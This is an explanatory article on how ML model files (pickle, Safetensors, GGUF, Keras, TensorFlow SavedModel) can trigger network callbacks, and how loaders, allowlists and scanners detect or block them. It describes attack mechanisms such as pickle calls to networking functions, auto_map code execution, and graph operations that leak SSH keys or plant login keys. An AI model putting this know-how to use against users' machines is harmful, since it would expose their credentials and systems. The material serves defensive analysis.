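# Network callbacks from AI model files: how they work, what they enable and how they are detected

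## Model files and the network traffic they should cause

A trained machine-learning model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful outputs. Using the model later requires exactly the same weights, so developers save them in a model file, or model artifact, which is often a set of files. The weights are stored in grids of numbers called tensors. A model file usually also holds settings that describe the model's structure and, for a language model, a chat template, which is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads.

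Many people who use a model did not train it. They download it from a model hub, a website where anyone can publish models. The largest public hub, Hugging Face, hosts millions of them. A publisher uploads the file, a library on the user's machine downloads it and saves a copy to disk, and a framework, the software that builds and runs models, opens the copy. PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras are among the most widely used frameworks. People also share model files privately, by email or through cloud storage.

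Once the copy is on disk, it can affect the machine at two main moments, loading and inference. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate phases of a model's life. During loading, or deserialization, the framework reads the file and rebuilds the model as a working object in memory. During inference, the model processes an input and returns an output without changing its weights. Training, which changes the weights, is another phase.

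Loading a model and running inference do not seem to require internet access, which suggests the rule of thumb that a model file should contain no web addresses. The rule is a reasonable first approximation, but it combines several claims, and how far each holds depends on the kind of file.

### Formats that store instructions and formats that store data

Some formats store a description of the finished model, while others store directions for building it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a scanner for model files, calls these data-based and code-based formats.

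Pickle, Python's own way of saving objects, is the most important code-based format. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python carries out one by one to build an object in memory. Most of the instructions do simple things, such as adding a number or putting items in a list, but a few import a function by name and call it. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, the file stores only the names of the function and its module, so the function's code has to come from software already on the user's machine. Legitimate models rely on these calls to rebuild their parts, but an attacker can name a different function instead, including one that opens a network connection. The documentation prominently warns users to load only pickle data they trust.

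Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle for model weights. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes of the file give the length of a header written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is raw numbers, and every byte of it must belong to a tensor, which leaves no gap for hiding a second file. The loader reads the header and fetches the numbers without looking up any function named in the file.

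PyTorch's *Safetensors* page describes the format as allowing only numerical tensor data, which is accurate except for an optional metadata field in the header. That field holds free-form text, which could include a web address. The header is JSON, and Python's documentation notes that loading untrusted JSON does not in itself create a way to run arbitrary code. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned an outside security audit of Safetensors. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the audit found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution.

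GGUF is another data-only format, commonly used to run language models on the user's own hardware. It stores a list of named values, then the tensors. The table compares these formats with two others that major frameworks use.

| Format | What the file stores | What happens on loading |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle (many PyTorch .pt, .pth and .bin files) | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Python carries out the instructions, including calls to installed functions |
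| Safetensors | A text header and raw numbers | The loader reads the header and fetches the numbers |
| GGUF | Named values, then tensors | The loader reads the values and fetches the tensors |
| Keras (.keras, .h5) | Weights and a description of the model's layers | The framework builds the layers from the description |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a computation graph, the network of operations that make up the model | The framework restores the graph and later executes it |

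The Keras and TensorFlow formats fall between pickle and Safetensors. Their files describe operations that the framework turns into something that runs, so they can be abused even where the format looks like plain data. Digregorio and colleagues point to a flaw disclosed in early 2025 that let a .keras file run an attacker's code on loading, even with Keras's safe mode on. A format specified as data-only can still be unsafe if its loader has a flaw.

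Even so, pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which publishers keep a model's files), all created between July 1, 2025 and June 30, 2026 and all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of the repositories, or 9.3%. To identify these files, they started with 10,125 whose extensions suggested pickle. They accepted 8,859 because Hugging Face's own pickle scanner had already returned a valid result for them. They loaded or inspected the rest, which confirmed 685 and ruled out 580; one file was inaccessible.

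The 9.3% figure measures how often a popular new model's repository holds at least one file that works by giving the user's machine instructions, whether or not those instructions are malicious. The sample leaves out older and less popular models, so the figure is not an estimate for the hub as a whole. The publishers include well-known companies such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular pickle-based model has 7.2 million downloads a month. Convenience is probably a large part of why developers use pickle. It can save a very wide range of Python objects, many of them automatically, so a developer can store a model with all its custom parts without writing extra code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page says the format "isn't going anywhere soon".

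### Why a stored model has no need of the network

During inference, the framework multiplies the numbers that represent the input by the model's weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and repeats this through the model's layers. The input and the weights are both in the machine's memory. A program must make a system call to the operating system to open a network connection, but Digregorio and colleagues observe that matrix operations generate no system calls. In their tests, the time added by tracing system calls during inference depended little on the size of the model.

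Loading a model file requires system calls to read it from disk, and larger files take more of them, but these calls concern files rather than the network. GGUF is explicitly designed to be self-sufficient. ggml's *gguf.md*, the format's specification, requires the model file to contain all the information needed to load the model. Other formats include less. For instance, a file that holds only weights leaves out the code for the model's architecture, which the user has to obtain separately. The user's software may well need the internet to fetch that code, but the weights play no part in fetching it.

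For each framework and phase, Digregorio and colleagues list the actions a model is expected to cause. Any action off the list is unexpected, and malicious actions are a subset of the unexpected ones. They argue that models differ from ordinary software because every model that runs in a given framework is a variation on what that framework can do. Two text editors, by contrast, may legitimately touch quite different files, so an observer who knows only that a program is a text editor will struggle to tell which of its actions are out of place.

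The lists are short, with between 4 and 21 entries each. While PyTorch loads a model, it may read files in Python's own folders and in the model's folder, write to certain temporary locations, print to the screen, check the time and adjust its own process. Network access is a separate category that covers creating a socket (the endpoint through which a program communicates) and opening a connection. It is not on the PyTorch loading list, or on the lists for loading a Keras model and for running inference in Keras or TensorFlow. To build the lists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models that they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each candidate entry by hand. The absence of network access therefore reflects both how benign models behaved and what the researchers decided to permit. They consider a model suspicious if it connects to a remote server when someone loads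 it from a local file.

Network traffic while a model is running is suspicious but not necessarily malicious, because much of the software that models run inside connects to the internet for unrelated reasons.

### Traffic from the surrounding software

The most obvious network traffic a model file causes is its download, but traffic can continue afterward. Hugging Face's Python library, huggingface_hub, keeps downloaded files in a local cache. Even when the cache holds the newest version of a file, the library's standard download function contacts the hub to check for a newer one, according to Hugging Face's *Environment variables* page. If the user has logged in, the library by default also attaches the user's access token, a credential, to every request to the hub. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* explains that the library's command-line tool also checks for updates to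 itself and, by default, prints a warning when a newer version is available on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

Hugging Face's libraries also collect some telemetry by default, which means they automatically report usage data to their developers. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* page, the training library TRL sends one message each time a user's program sets up a trainer. The message includes the TRL version, the type of model architecture and the name of the graphics processor, but not dataset names, file paths or model identifiers. The server also receives the sender's IP address, as it would with any web request.

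Users can turn most of this off. One setting disables telemetry across Hugging Face's libraries, and another, offline mode, stops all calls to the hub. Offline mode also helps with diagnosis. Hostile code in a model file can ignore it, so a connection that persists in offline mode needs another explanation, though the cause may still be harmless.

Even careful researchers can confuse the two sources of traffic. A collection of test models used by several research groups included a text-classification model labeled "malicious". ModelTracer, a detection tool, also flagged the model because a socket was created while it loaded. Digregorio and colleagues examined the file and found no malicious payload. Loading the model had caused Python to import huggingface_hub, and one of that library's dependencies ran a small network probe as it started up. Their own system starts such libraries before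 it begins monitoring the model, so it did not count the probe against the file.

### Callbacks and related terms

A callback is a connection to an outside server that a model file itself causes when someone loads or runs it. (This is unrelated to the programming term for a function passed to other code.) A callback has a different cause from a telemetry message, but the two may look the same on the network, because each can be one short web request that reveals the sender's IP address.

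A beacon is a repeated callback that compromised software uses to report in and check for instructions. The server and channel through which an attacker sends those instructions are called command and control. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, applies the term to all the techniques attackers use to communicate with systems they control inside a victim's network. *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), uses the US standards agency's definition of exfiltration, the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system".

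### Three readings of the rule

With these terms in place, the rule that a model file should contain no web addresses can be taken in three ways.

- No address: the file contains no outbound reference, meaning no web address, IP address or domain name.
- No capability: the file contains nothing able to open a connection, such as an instruction to call a networking function.
- No connection: no connection occurs when someone loads or runs the file.

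The no-address reading is the literal one and is easy to check, mostly with a text search, but it is a poor guide to what a file will do. ggml's specification for GGUF files includes standard metadata fields for the addresses of the model's homepage, licence and repository. A file with all three filled in breaks the no-address rule three times, but these addresses are there for people to read, and having them in the file opens no connection.

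A connection can also occur without an address in the model file. For example, a Safetensors file with an empty metadata field contains tensor names and numbers but no address. If a script requests that file through the hub library in the usual way, the library contacts Hugging Face to check for a newer version, even if the file is already in the local cache.

That connection is harmless, but a hostile connection can also lack a readable address. MITRE catalogues malware that calculates at run time the domain name it will contact, and malware whose operators post their server's address, often encoded, on a legitimate website. These entries cover malware in general, but a pickle file can call ordinary Python functions, and the format does not require an attacker to write addresses in plain text.

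The no-capability reading is therefore closer to the purpose of the rule. A file that meets it cannot cause a callback, whatever text it contains. This reading is harder to check, because one has to know which instructions and operations in each format can reach the network, and allow for loader flaws like those Keras had. One can test the no-connection reading directly by running the model and watching for connections. But a run without connections does not prove that the file lacks the capability, since code can wait for a condition that the test never met.

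Taken literally, the no-connection reading is also too strict, because a routine version check would violate it. A user should instead want loading and running the file to cause only connections that the same software would also make with a harmless file of the same kind.

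## Code that runs when a file is loaded

A pickle file can call functions while it loads, which makes pickle the clearest exception to the idea that model files have no capabilities of their own. A publisher can also include Python files with the weights, and the loading software may run them. In both cases, someone else's code can run on the user's machine before the model has processed any input.

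### Pickle as a stack machine

The part of Python that reads pickle files is a stack machine. It keeps its working values in a pile, called the stack, and most instructions add a value to the top or take values off. A second store, the memo, holds objects that will be used again. According to Python's notes on the pickle instructions, the machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It carries out each instruction once, in order, until it reaches STOP. The value then on top of the stack is the loaded object.

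Five instructions are enough to make Python print a word. The table follows a harmless file that prints "hello", with the top of the stack on the right. (A real file of this kind would also begin with an instruction that gives the format's version and leaves the stack unchanged.)

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterward |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the names "builtins" and "print" | Imports Python's print function and adds it to the stack | print function |
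| UNICODE, with the text "hello" | Adds the text | print function, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text in a tuple, a fixed list that here has one item | print function, ("hello",) |
| REDUCE | Takes off both items, calls the function with the text, and adds what the function returns | None |
| STOP | Takes off the top item and hands it to the user as the loaded object | empty |

The fourth instruction prints the word on the screen. The print function returns None, Python's placeholder for an absent value, so a user who expected a model receives None instead. In a hostile file, later instructions can discard the returned value and build a working model, so the user may notice nothing wrong.

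If the file named a networking function instead of print, and gave an address instead of the word, REDUCE would open a connection at the same point. The user would not yet have run the model, and might have loaded the file only to inspect it.

The pickle machine's simplicity offers little protection, because the functions it calls can be as complicated as anything else in Python. One of them, eval, evaluates text as Python code. A pickle file stores functions only by name, but it can also contain code as text and call eval to run it.

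Harmless models use the same instructions. When a developer saves an object, its class can specify a function and arguments that will rebuild it, and pickle writes these into the file. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that a saved PyTorch file is by default a ZIP archive. One entry, data.pkl, is a pickle, and a separate folder usually holds the raw numbers. Loading the pickle calls PyTorch functions that reassemble the numbers into tensors. A REDUCE instruction alone is therefore not a sign of an attack, and an inspector has to know which function it calls and with what arguments.

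Python's developers gave up on making pickle safe for untrusted files long before public model hubs existed. In version 2.3, released in 2003, they removed some checks from the loading code. According to Python's notes, nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee safety, and no use case justified the effort.

### Import, invocation and alteration

Qin and colleagues sort pickle's security-sensitive instructions into import, invocation and alteration instructions. Import instructions, such as GLOBAL, fetch a function or class. Importing alone can have side effects, because Python runs a module's start-up code the first time it imports the module. This is why the text-classification model that ModelTracer flagged created a socket even though it contained no malicious payload.

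Invocation instructions use what the file has imported. REDUCE calls a function, and several others create an object from a class. BUILD restores an object's saved state, calling the object's own method for this if it has one.

Alteration instructions change an existing object, for example by adding an entry to a list or dictionary. Nearly every model needs them, but they can also change objects outside the model. Qin and colleagues give the example of a registry where Python keeps numbered shortcuts for imports. A file that changes the registry can change which function a later instruction fetches.

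An attacker can also delay the network connection. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a safer loader for pickle models, includes this among the attacks the loader is meant to stop. The file replaces one of the model's methods with a reference to the attacker's function, which runs when the user's program later calls the method. Such a file could load without any network traffic and connect during the first inference.

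### Python files shipped beside the weights

The second route uses Python code in the model's repository and does not require pickle. A repository often includes a settings file called config.json, which Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, reads to determine what kind of model to build. The library contains code for many architectures, but a publisher with a new or unusual one may need to supply the code. The publisher puts Python files in the repository and adds an entry called auto_map to config.json that gives their location. For example, the entry might pair AutoModel, one of the library's general-purpose loaders, with a class called ExampleModel in the file modeling_example.py.

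The library runs these files only if the user allows it, normally by setting trust_remote_code to True. The code is called "remote" because of where it comes from, but it runs on the user's own machine, with the same access to files, credentials and the network as the program that loads the model. The setting allows any code in the files to run, including code that has nothing to do with defining the model. Python executes a file from top to bottom when it imports it, so a network request near the top goes out before the library has read any weights.

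ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes a campaign in which attackers used auto_map to point to files that stole credentials. The security company JFrog found the campaign in November 2026. One repository contained no weights, so a scanner that inspects only pickle files would have had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

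Python files give an attacker more freedom than pickle instructions do, since they can contain loops, conditions and new functions. Loading a repository can still run hostile code through auto_map even if all its weights are in Safetensors. Neither the weights nor config.json has to contain a web address, because the auto_map entry needs only the name of a neighboring file.

The main defense is to leave trust_remote_code off unless someone has read the Python files. ThreatRoundup also advises users to pin the download to a specific version of the repository. Otherwise the publisher could replace the files after the user has checked them.

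PyTorch has a similar feature, torch.hub.load, which fetches a model together with its code. According to PyTorch's release notes, *pypi torch 2.11.0*, the function used to give only a warning by default. Since version 2.11, it has asked for confirmation before running code from a repository that is not on the user's trusted list. The prompt shows users that they have a decision to make, but many cannot judge the code they are approving.

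PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that "Pytorch models are programs" and recommends distributing weights and Python code separately. Users can then get the code from a source they have some reason to trust, such as an established library, and treat weights from elsewhere as data.

### PyTorch's weights-only loading

A loader can block unwanted imports from a pickle file. Python calls a method named find_class whenever a pickle file refers to a function or class by name, and Python's documentation shows how to replace this method with one that accepts only names on an allowlist. If the list omits print, the "hello" file would fail at its first instruction, before print reaches the stack and REDUCE can call it.

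PyTorch's weights-only loading applies the same idea to models. With weights_only=True, the loader accepts only some basic types and the functions and classes needed to rebuild a dictionary of named tensors. The loader's source file, *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, lists examples such as Python's ordered dictionary and PyTorch's functions for rebuilding tensors. The loader also does not import anything new that a model file refers to.

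PyTorch introduced the setting as an option in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. *BC-Breaking Change*, the November 2024 announcement by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, cited the case of a ByteDance intern who had planted code in model checkpoints to attack a training cluster. It promised only that the new default would "incrementally improve the safety" of loading. Files that contain plain tensors should load as before, but those that store a whole model object now fail to load unless the user changes the setting.

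Such failures are fairly common. Kellas and colleagues examined the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle, and traced the functions used in 1,426 of them. In 219 of those 1,426 (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the default allowlist excludes. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

When loading fails, PyTorch's error message lists two remedies, to be used only if the file is trusted. The user can add the missing function to the allowlist or turn off weights-only loading. The second remedy is simpler but removes the protection entirely.

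Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a text-processing library, explicitly turns off weights-only loading because its models need functions outside the allowed list. Someone using an up-to-date copy of PyTorch may therefore load a flair model without this protection and get no warning from PyTorch. An administrator can prevent this by setting the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1, which overrides every call to PyTorch's loading function. Models like flair's will then fail to load.

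### Flaws in the restricted loader

Weights-only loading has also had flaws. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an advisory in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, disclosed in April 2025 that a malicious model could run code even with weights_only=True. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected every PyTorch version before 2.6.0, and the advisory rates it as critical. Ji'an Zhou, who discovered it, pointed out that people had turned the setting on to avoid this kind of attack because PyTorch's documentation had described it as safe.

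The flaw was apparently in how PyTorch chose a loader, not in the allowlist. PyTorch can also save a model as a TorchScript program, which has a separate loader, and the fix seems to have stopped the main loading function from passing files to that loader when the setting is on. If so, a hostile file could, before the fix, avoid the restricted pickle reader and its allowlist.

Version 2.6 fixed CVE-2025-32434, so that flaw never affected a release in which weights-only loading was the default, but a second flaw did. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes how a malicious file can corrupt memory during weights-only loading, which could let it run code. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists 2.10.0 as the fixed version and the 2.6.0 package in one Debian release as vulnerable. ThreatRoundup's advice to use PyTorch 2.6 or later is too weak,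 because 2.10 is the earliest version with both fixes.

These flaws are a reason to update PyTorch and add other defenses, but not to turn off weights-only loading. Without it, an attacker can run code just by naming a function in the file, without having to exploit a fault in the loader.

### PickleBall's allowlists from library source code

PyTorch's default allowlist is the same for every model, so it rejects many harmless ones. PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate allowlist for each type of model. Because the publisher's training script is rarely available, PickleBall uses the source code of the library that loads the model, which shows which parts a model of that type should contain. The model's documentation usually identifies this library.

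PickleBall starts with the class that defines the model and keeps a queue of classes to examine. For each class, it follows one of two rules:

- If the class specifies a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall permits the file to import and call that function. It then adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
- Otherwise, PickleBall permits the file to import the class, and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.

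It examines each class only once and stops when the queue is empty. It produces a list of permitted imports and a much shorter list of permitted calls. For YOLOv11, a family of image-recognition models, the import list has 1,816 entries and the call list has 61. Producing the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library and has to be repeated only when the library changes.

PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the lists. If a file contains an import that is not permitted, PickleBall supplies an inert stand-in and raises a security error only if something tries to use it. Delaying the error helps because Python code is hard to analyze completely, and because models often include leftover training details that inference doesn't need. Twelve flair models loaded correctly even though the analysis had missed some of their classes.

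The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and 252 benign models from 16 libraries. Other researchers' scanners had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to evade existing scanners. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, whichever library's allowlist it used. It loaded 201 of the benign models, which produced the same output as when loaded with ordinary pickle, and blocked the other 51.

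PyTorch's weights-only loading also blocked all 84 malicious files, but it refused 95 benign models. The test therefore shows an advantage over weights-only loading in compatibility but not in security. The table shows how many benign models each method loaded.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded by weights-only | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
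| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

The refusal rates, 20.2% for PickleBall and 37.7% for weights-only loading, depend heavily on the mix of libraries. YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 refusals, so its rate would have been lower in a sample with fewer of them. The 15.4% from the survey of popular repositories probably better reflects how often weights-only loading fails in practice, although it is the share of repositories with at least one incompatible model.

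Most of the refusals had mundane causes. Kellas and colleagues attribute the YOLO failures to models referring to a class by a shorter name than the one on the allowlist. The two MeloTTS models failed because they loaded another pickle file during inference.

Better analysis could fix many of these cases, but some allowlist entries would be risky to add. Qin and colleagues note that YOLO models may need potentially harmful functions such as getattr, which looks up part of an object by name. An attacker could use getattr to reach functions that are not on the allowlist.

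PickleBall's perfect score against malicious files also has limits, because none of the 84 files was designed to defeat it by combining permitted functions in a harmful way. All of them relied on calling functions that have no role in rebuilding a model, which an allowlist prevents. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attack using only permitted functions might be possible, though they knew of none. The allowlists leave some room for one. The YOLOv11 list permits 1,816 imports, while the YOLOv11 models in the test requested only 63, some of which were not on the list. PickleBall also depends on the library being trustworthy.

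### What conversion removes and what it leaves

Another response is to stop using pickle. A conversion program loads the pickle file, takes out the tensors and writes them to a data-only file such as Safetensors. The new format cannot store the pickle file's function calls, so they do not carry over. Anyone who loads only the converted weights avoids running code through pickle.

The conversion program still has to read the original file, so code in that file could run during conversion, a risk that later users of the converted file avoid. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer reported a weakness in the service that Hugging Face ran for converting models to Safetensors. According to The Hacker News, a hijacked model submitted for conversion could compromise the service. The attacker could then pose as the service's conversion bot and request changes to any repository on the hub.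 It is safer to convert a file with weights-only loading, on an isolated machine that has no valuable credentials or network access.

Converting a model to Safetensors also does not delete the original pickle file. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers often keep the pickle version for older software, and that repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. Users of these repositories are protected only if their software loads the Safetensors copy. Adapting a converted model can also reintroduce pickle files. The researchers found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included an extra pickle file recording the training settings.

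Pickle seems less common in newer repositories. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues, who reported 9.3%, used nearly the same popularity threshold but covered only repositories created in the year to June 2026. The two studies identified pickle files differently, but most of the gap probably reflects the age of the repositories. Old models can stay popular for years, so a decline among new ones won't quickly remove the risk.

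Converting the weights does not change the rest of the repository, including settings, chat templates, any Python files and the auto_map entry that points to them. A user who sets trust_remote_code to True is therefore no safer than before.

Some target formats may carry risks too. TensorFlow SavedModel and ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, store the model's operations as well as its weights. Kellas and colleagues note that some of these operations could be abused in specific settings, although they knew of no real attacks that had abused them.

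## Network operations inside the model's computation graph

A TensorFlow SavedModel can open a network connection without pickle or any Python file from the publisher. TensorFlow has built-in operations that read files and send messages, and a model can include them alongside its ordinary arithmetic. Moving a model from pickle to SavedModel therefore prevents callbacks that rely on pickle, but not callbacks made through these operations.

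### A graph that TensorFlow executes

A SavedModel is a folder. TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format* explains that the folder contains the complete program, so a user can run it without the code that built the model. The folder's saved_model.pb file stores the computation graph in Protocol Buffers, Google's binary format for structured data. Each node of the graph is an operation, such as multiplying two tensors, and the edges show where each result goes next.

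The model file lists each operation and its settings, but the code for standard operations is in the TensorFlow installation on the user's machine. A graph can therefore use the operations TensorFlow provides, which go well beyond arithmetic. According to an older version of TensorFlow's security guidance, a running graph may read and write files, send and receive data over the network, and start other processes. The graph runs with the permissions of the TensorFlow process.

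TensorFlow's current guidance is that models are programs and that using an untrusted one is equivalent to running untrusted code. The developers treat a problem as a vulnerability only if it arises in a use they have described as safe, which excludes running untrusted models. A network operation in a SavedModel works as designed, so users can't count on an update to remove it.

Weights can also be a risk, even when the user trusts the graph. TensorFlow variables can hold text as well as numbers, and a checkpoint file stores their values. If a program uses a saved variable to decide which file to open or which server to contact, a malicious checkpoint can change the target.

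### Operations that can open a connection

TensorFlow's DebugIdentity operation lets developers see the numbers inside a running model. It passes its input on unchanged and sends a copy to each destination on a list, which TensorFlow's reference page describes as an optional setting. According to *debug.proto*, the source file that defines the TensorFlow debugger's settings, a destination can be a file on disk, a function in the same program, or a server that receives the copy over the network. The file's example server is on the developer's own machine, but the address could also be an outside server's, so a model could send data out this way and still give correct answers.

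TensorFlow also supports remote procedure calls, in which a program asks another machine to run a function and return the result. These calls help developers spread work across machines. According to TensorFlow's documentation page *tf.distribute.experimental.rpc.Client*, the developer supplies the server's address when creating a client. Each call sends the name of a function and a list of tensors, and returns the server's reply. Because tensors can hold text, a call can send a file's contents out of the machine or bring a program in.

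Both kinds of operation take the destination as an ordinary parameter. A text search will find an address written out in the graph but can miss one that the graph reads from a variable.

### An automated search of TensorFlow

TensorFlow has thousands of functions, and their names do not always make clear what they can do. In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched for functions with any of four abilities that malware typically needs.

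- File read lets an attacker collect credentials and other private data.
- File write lets an attacker plant programs or change settings.
- Network send carries stolen data to the attacker's server.
- Network receive brings in commands or further malware.

A function also has to be persistent, meaning that TensorFlow saves it as part of the model. Otherwise it runs only in the developer's own program.

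The researchers gave an LLM-based agent the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0. The agent repeatedly reasoned about what to do next, used a tool and read the result. It had one tool for identifying functions that are kept when a model is saved and another for judging whether such a function could provide any of the four abilities. Two more tools let it look up TensorFlow's documentation and search the web for discussions and bug reports that might mention undocumented behavior.

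For each function it found, the agent described how it could be abused and wrote example code. Nabeel and Starov recommend that a person check the code, because LLMs sometimes struggle to write working examples for such rarely used functions. The table shows the seven examples they verified by hand.

| Ability | What the operations normally do |
|---|---|
| File read | Build a dataset from a file; fill a lookup table from a text file |
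| File write | Save a list of tensors; print text to a file |
| Network receive | Set up a client for remote procedure calls |
| Network send | Make a remote procedure call; copy a tensor to a debugging destination |

Nabeel and Starov argue that scanners miss these operations because their main purpose is something else. This explanation fits the debugging operation well, but the remote-procedure operations exist to communicate over a network, and the paper describes such calls as a conspicuous warning sign. They do not report how often the agent was wrong or how many suitable functions it missed. Their list shows that a graph can have all four abilities, but not how many operations a scanner would need to cover.

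They also built two demonstrations around a toy model that multiplies its input by a stored number. One reads a private file and sends it to a server. The other downloads a program and sets the user's command-line shell to start it later. Both pass data through a Python function. TensorFlow normally saves only a reference to such a function, not its code, so the examples may not work as printed on another machine.

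### Four working attacks

*My model is malware to you* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, because two other research teams have since run its attack files. Zhu and colleagues identified 1,083 persistent functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0, used an LLM to classify what each could do, and built four attacks using 20 of them. According to Digregorio and colleagues, one of the teams that ran the files, two of the attacks involve SSH, a standard system for logging in to a machine remotely.

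| Attack | What the model does | What it sends out |
|---|---|---|
| IP exposure | Contacts the attacker's server | A request that reveals the user's IP address |
| File leak | Reads a sensitive file, such as a private SSH key | The file's contents |
| Code execution | Creates a Python file that overrides imports of widely used libraries | Nothing, in this description |
| Shell access | Adds the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in over SSH | The user's name on the machine |

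The last two attacks gain control indirectly, by writing files. The planted Python file runs only when a later program imports one of the libraries it overrides. The added key is useful only if the machine accepts SSH logins and the attacker can reach the machine, which a firewall may prevent. An inspector looking for callbacks has to consider file writes as well as network operations, because a planted file could open a connection days later, from a different program, when the model is no longer running.

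Zhu and colleagues tested the four attacks against the checks on Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub and against ModelScan, an open-source scanner. None of these detected any of the attacks. The researchers reported the results to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan's developers.

### Why a loading test misses them

TensorFlow runs a SavedModel's main calculation only when the user supplies an input, so a network operation placed in that calculation also runs only then. Digregorio and colleagues detected all four attacks during inference. A test that only loads the model and checks for connections would miss them. Even running the model once may not be enough, because a TensorFlow graph can include conditions that the test input does not meet.

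Security companies' documentation is inconsistent about when malicious operations in a model's graph run. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* lists loading as the trigger, although its examples put the file operations in a function that runs when the user calls the model. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* classifies such operations as runtime threats, which inference triggers, but also warns that a SavedModel contains code that runs on loading. The demonstrations indicate that inference triggers the attacks described here. Loading is still not safe, since TensorFlow advises users who load an untrusted graph to assume that it can run arbitrary code.

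The timing also limits what large surveys can show about how common these attacks are. Digregorio and colleagues analyzed 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, but only PyTorch and Keras files, and only while loading them. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a runtime scanner that also runs inference and supports SavedModel. Ali and Case used it to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious models, none in a TensorFlow format.

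That result is mildly reassuring at best, because TensorFlow and Keras models together made up only 0.8% of the scan, or roughly 1,200 models. An attack that affected one TensorFlow model in several thousand could easily be missing from a sample that small. Keras users can also be exposed, because one of Keras's layer types can load an external SavedModel.

### Inspecting operations and their parameters

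The simplest way to inspect a graph is to list its operations and flag suspicious names. Palo Alto Networks' scanner has a rule that flags any operation that is not a standard part of TensorFlow, but this rule would not catch attacks built from TensorFlow's own operations. Another rule uses a list of standard operations that attackers can exploit, such as ReadFile and WriteFile, but its coverage depends on how complete the list is.

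Judging operations by name can also cause false alarms. JFrog notes that many legitimate models use ReadFile to load input data from a user-supplied path. It therefore recommends listing each file operation with its inputs and judging the path. According to Ali and Case, Zhu and colleagues proposed a similar method that also covers network destinations. The table gives examples of how a parameter can change the assessment.

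| Operation | Probably harmless | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | A path that the user supplies | A fixed path to a private key |
| Write a file | An output folder that the user chooses | A fixed path to the machine's login keys |
| Copy a tensor for debugging | A destination on the same machine | An outside server |
| Make a remote procedure call | A server that the user specifies | An unfamiliar server fixed in the graph |

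In a downloaded model, network operations are more suspicious than file operations. The publisher has no obvious reason to leave a debugger connected to an outside server and cannot know the addresses of the user's own machines. If the graph contains a fixed outside destination, the publisher should be able to explain it.

JFrog's instructions for inspecting a model load it into TensorFlow to list its operations. Under TensorFlow's guidance, this counts as running untrusted code. It is safer to read saved_model.pb with a Protocol Buffers parser, which does not build or execute the graph, or to inspect the model on an isolated machine.

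### What static scanners flagged

Ali and Case ran four static scanners on the files from Zhu and colleagues. PickleScan and Fickling do not support SavedModel. ModelScan flagged the file-leak and shell-access models because their graphs contained remote-procedure operations. ModelAudit flagged all four models, but its warnings were about operations that save, restore and merge checkpoints.

Ali and Case did not count any of these flags as detections because both scanners reported the same findings for benign models that contained those operations.

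The decision is easy to defend for ModelAudit because saving and restoring weights is routine, and its scan results listed the same reason for all four models even though they do quite different things. *ModelAudit Scanners*, Promptfoo's documentation for the tool, lists file access, embedded Python functions and operations that could run code or system commands among the things its SavedModel scanner looks for, but not network operations.

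ModelScan's case is more debatable. A remote-procedure operation can send data out of the machine, so the flag helps an inspector find a relevant part of the graph, though it does not prove an attack. Ali and Case do not report how many benign models contain such operations. If few do, a person could reasonably check the destination in each. ModelScan would still have missed the IP-exposure model, which probably used the debugging operation instead.

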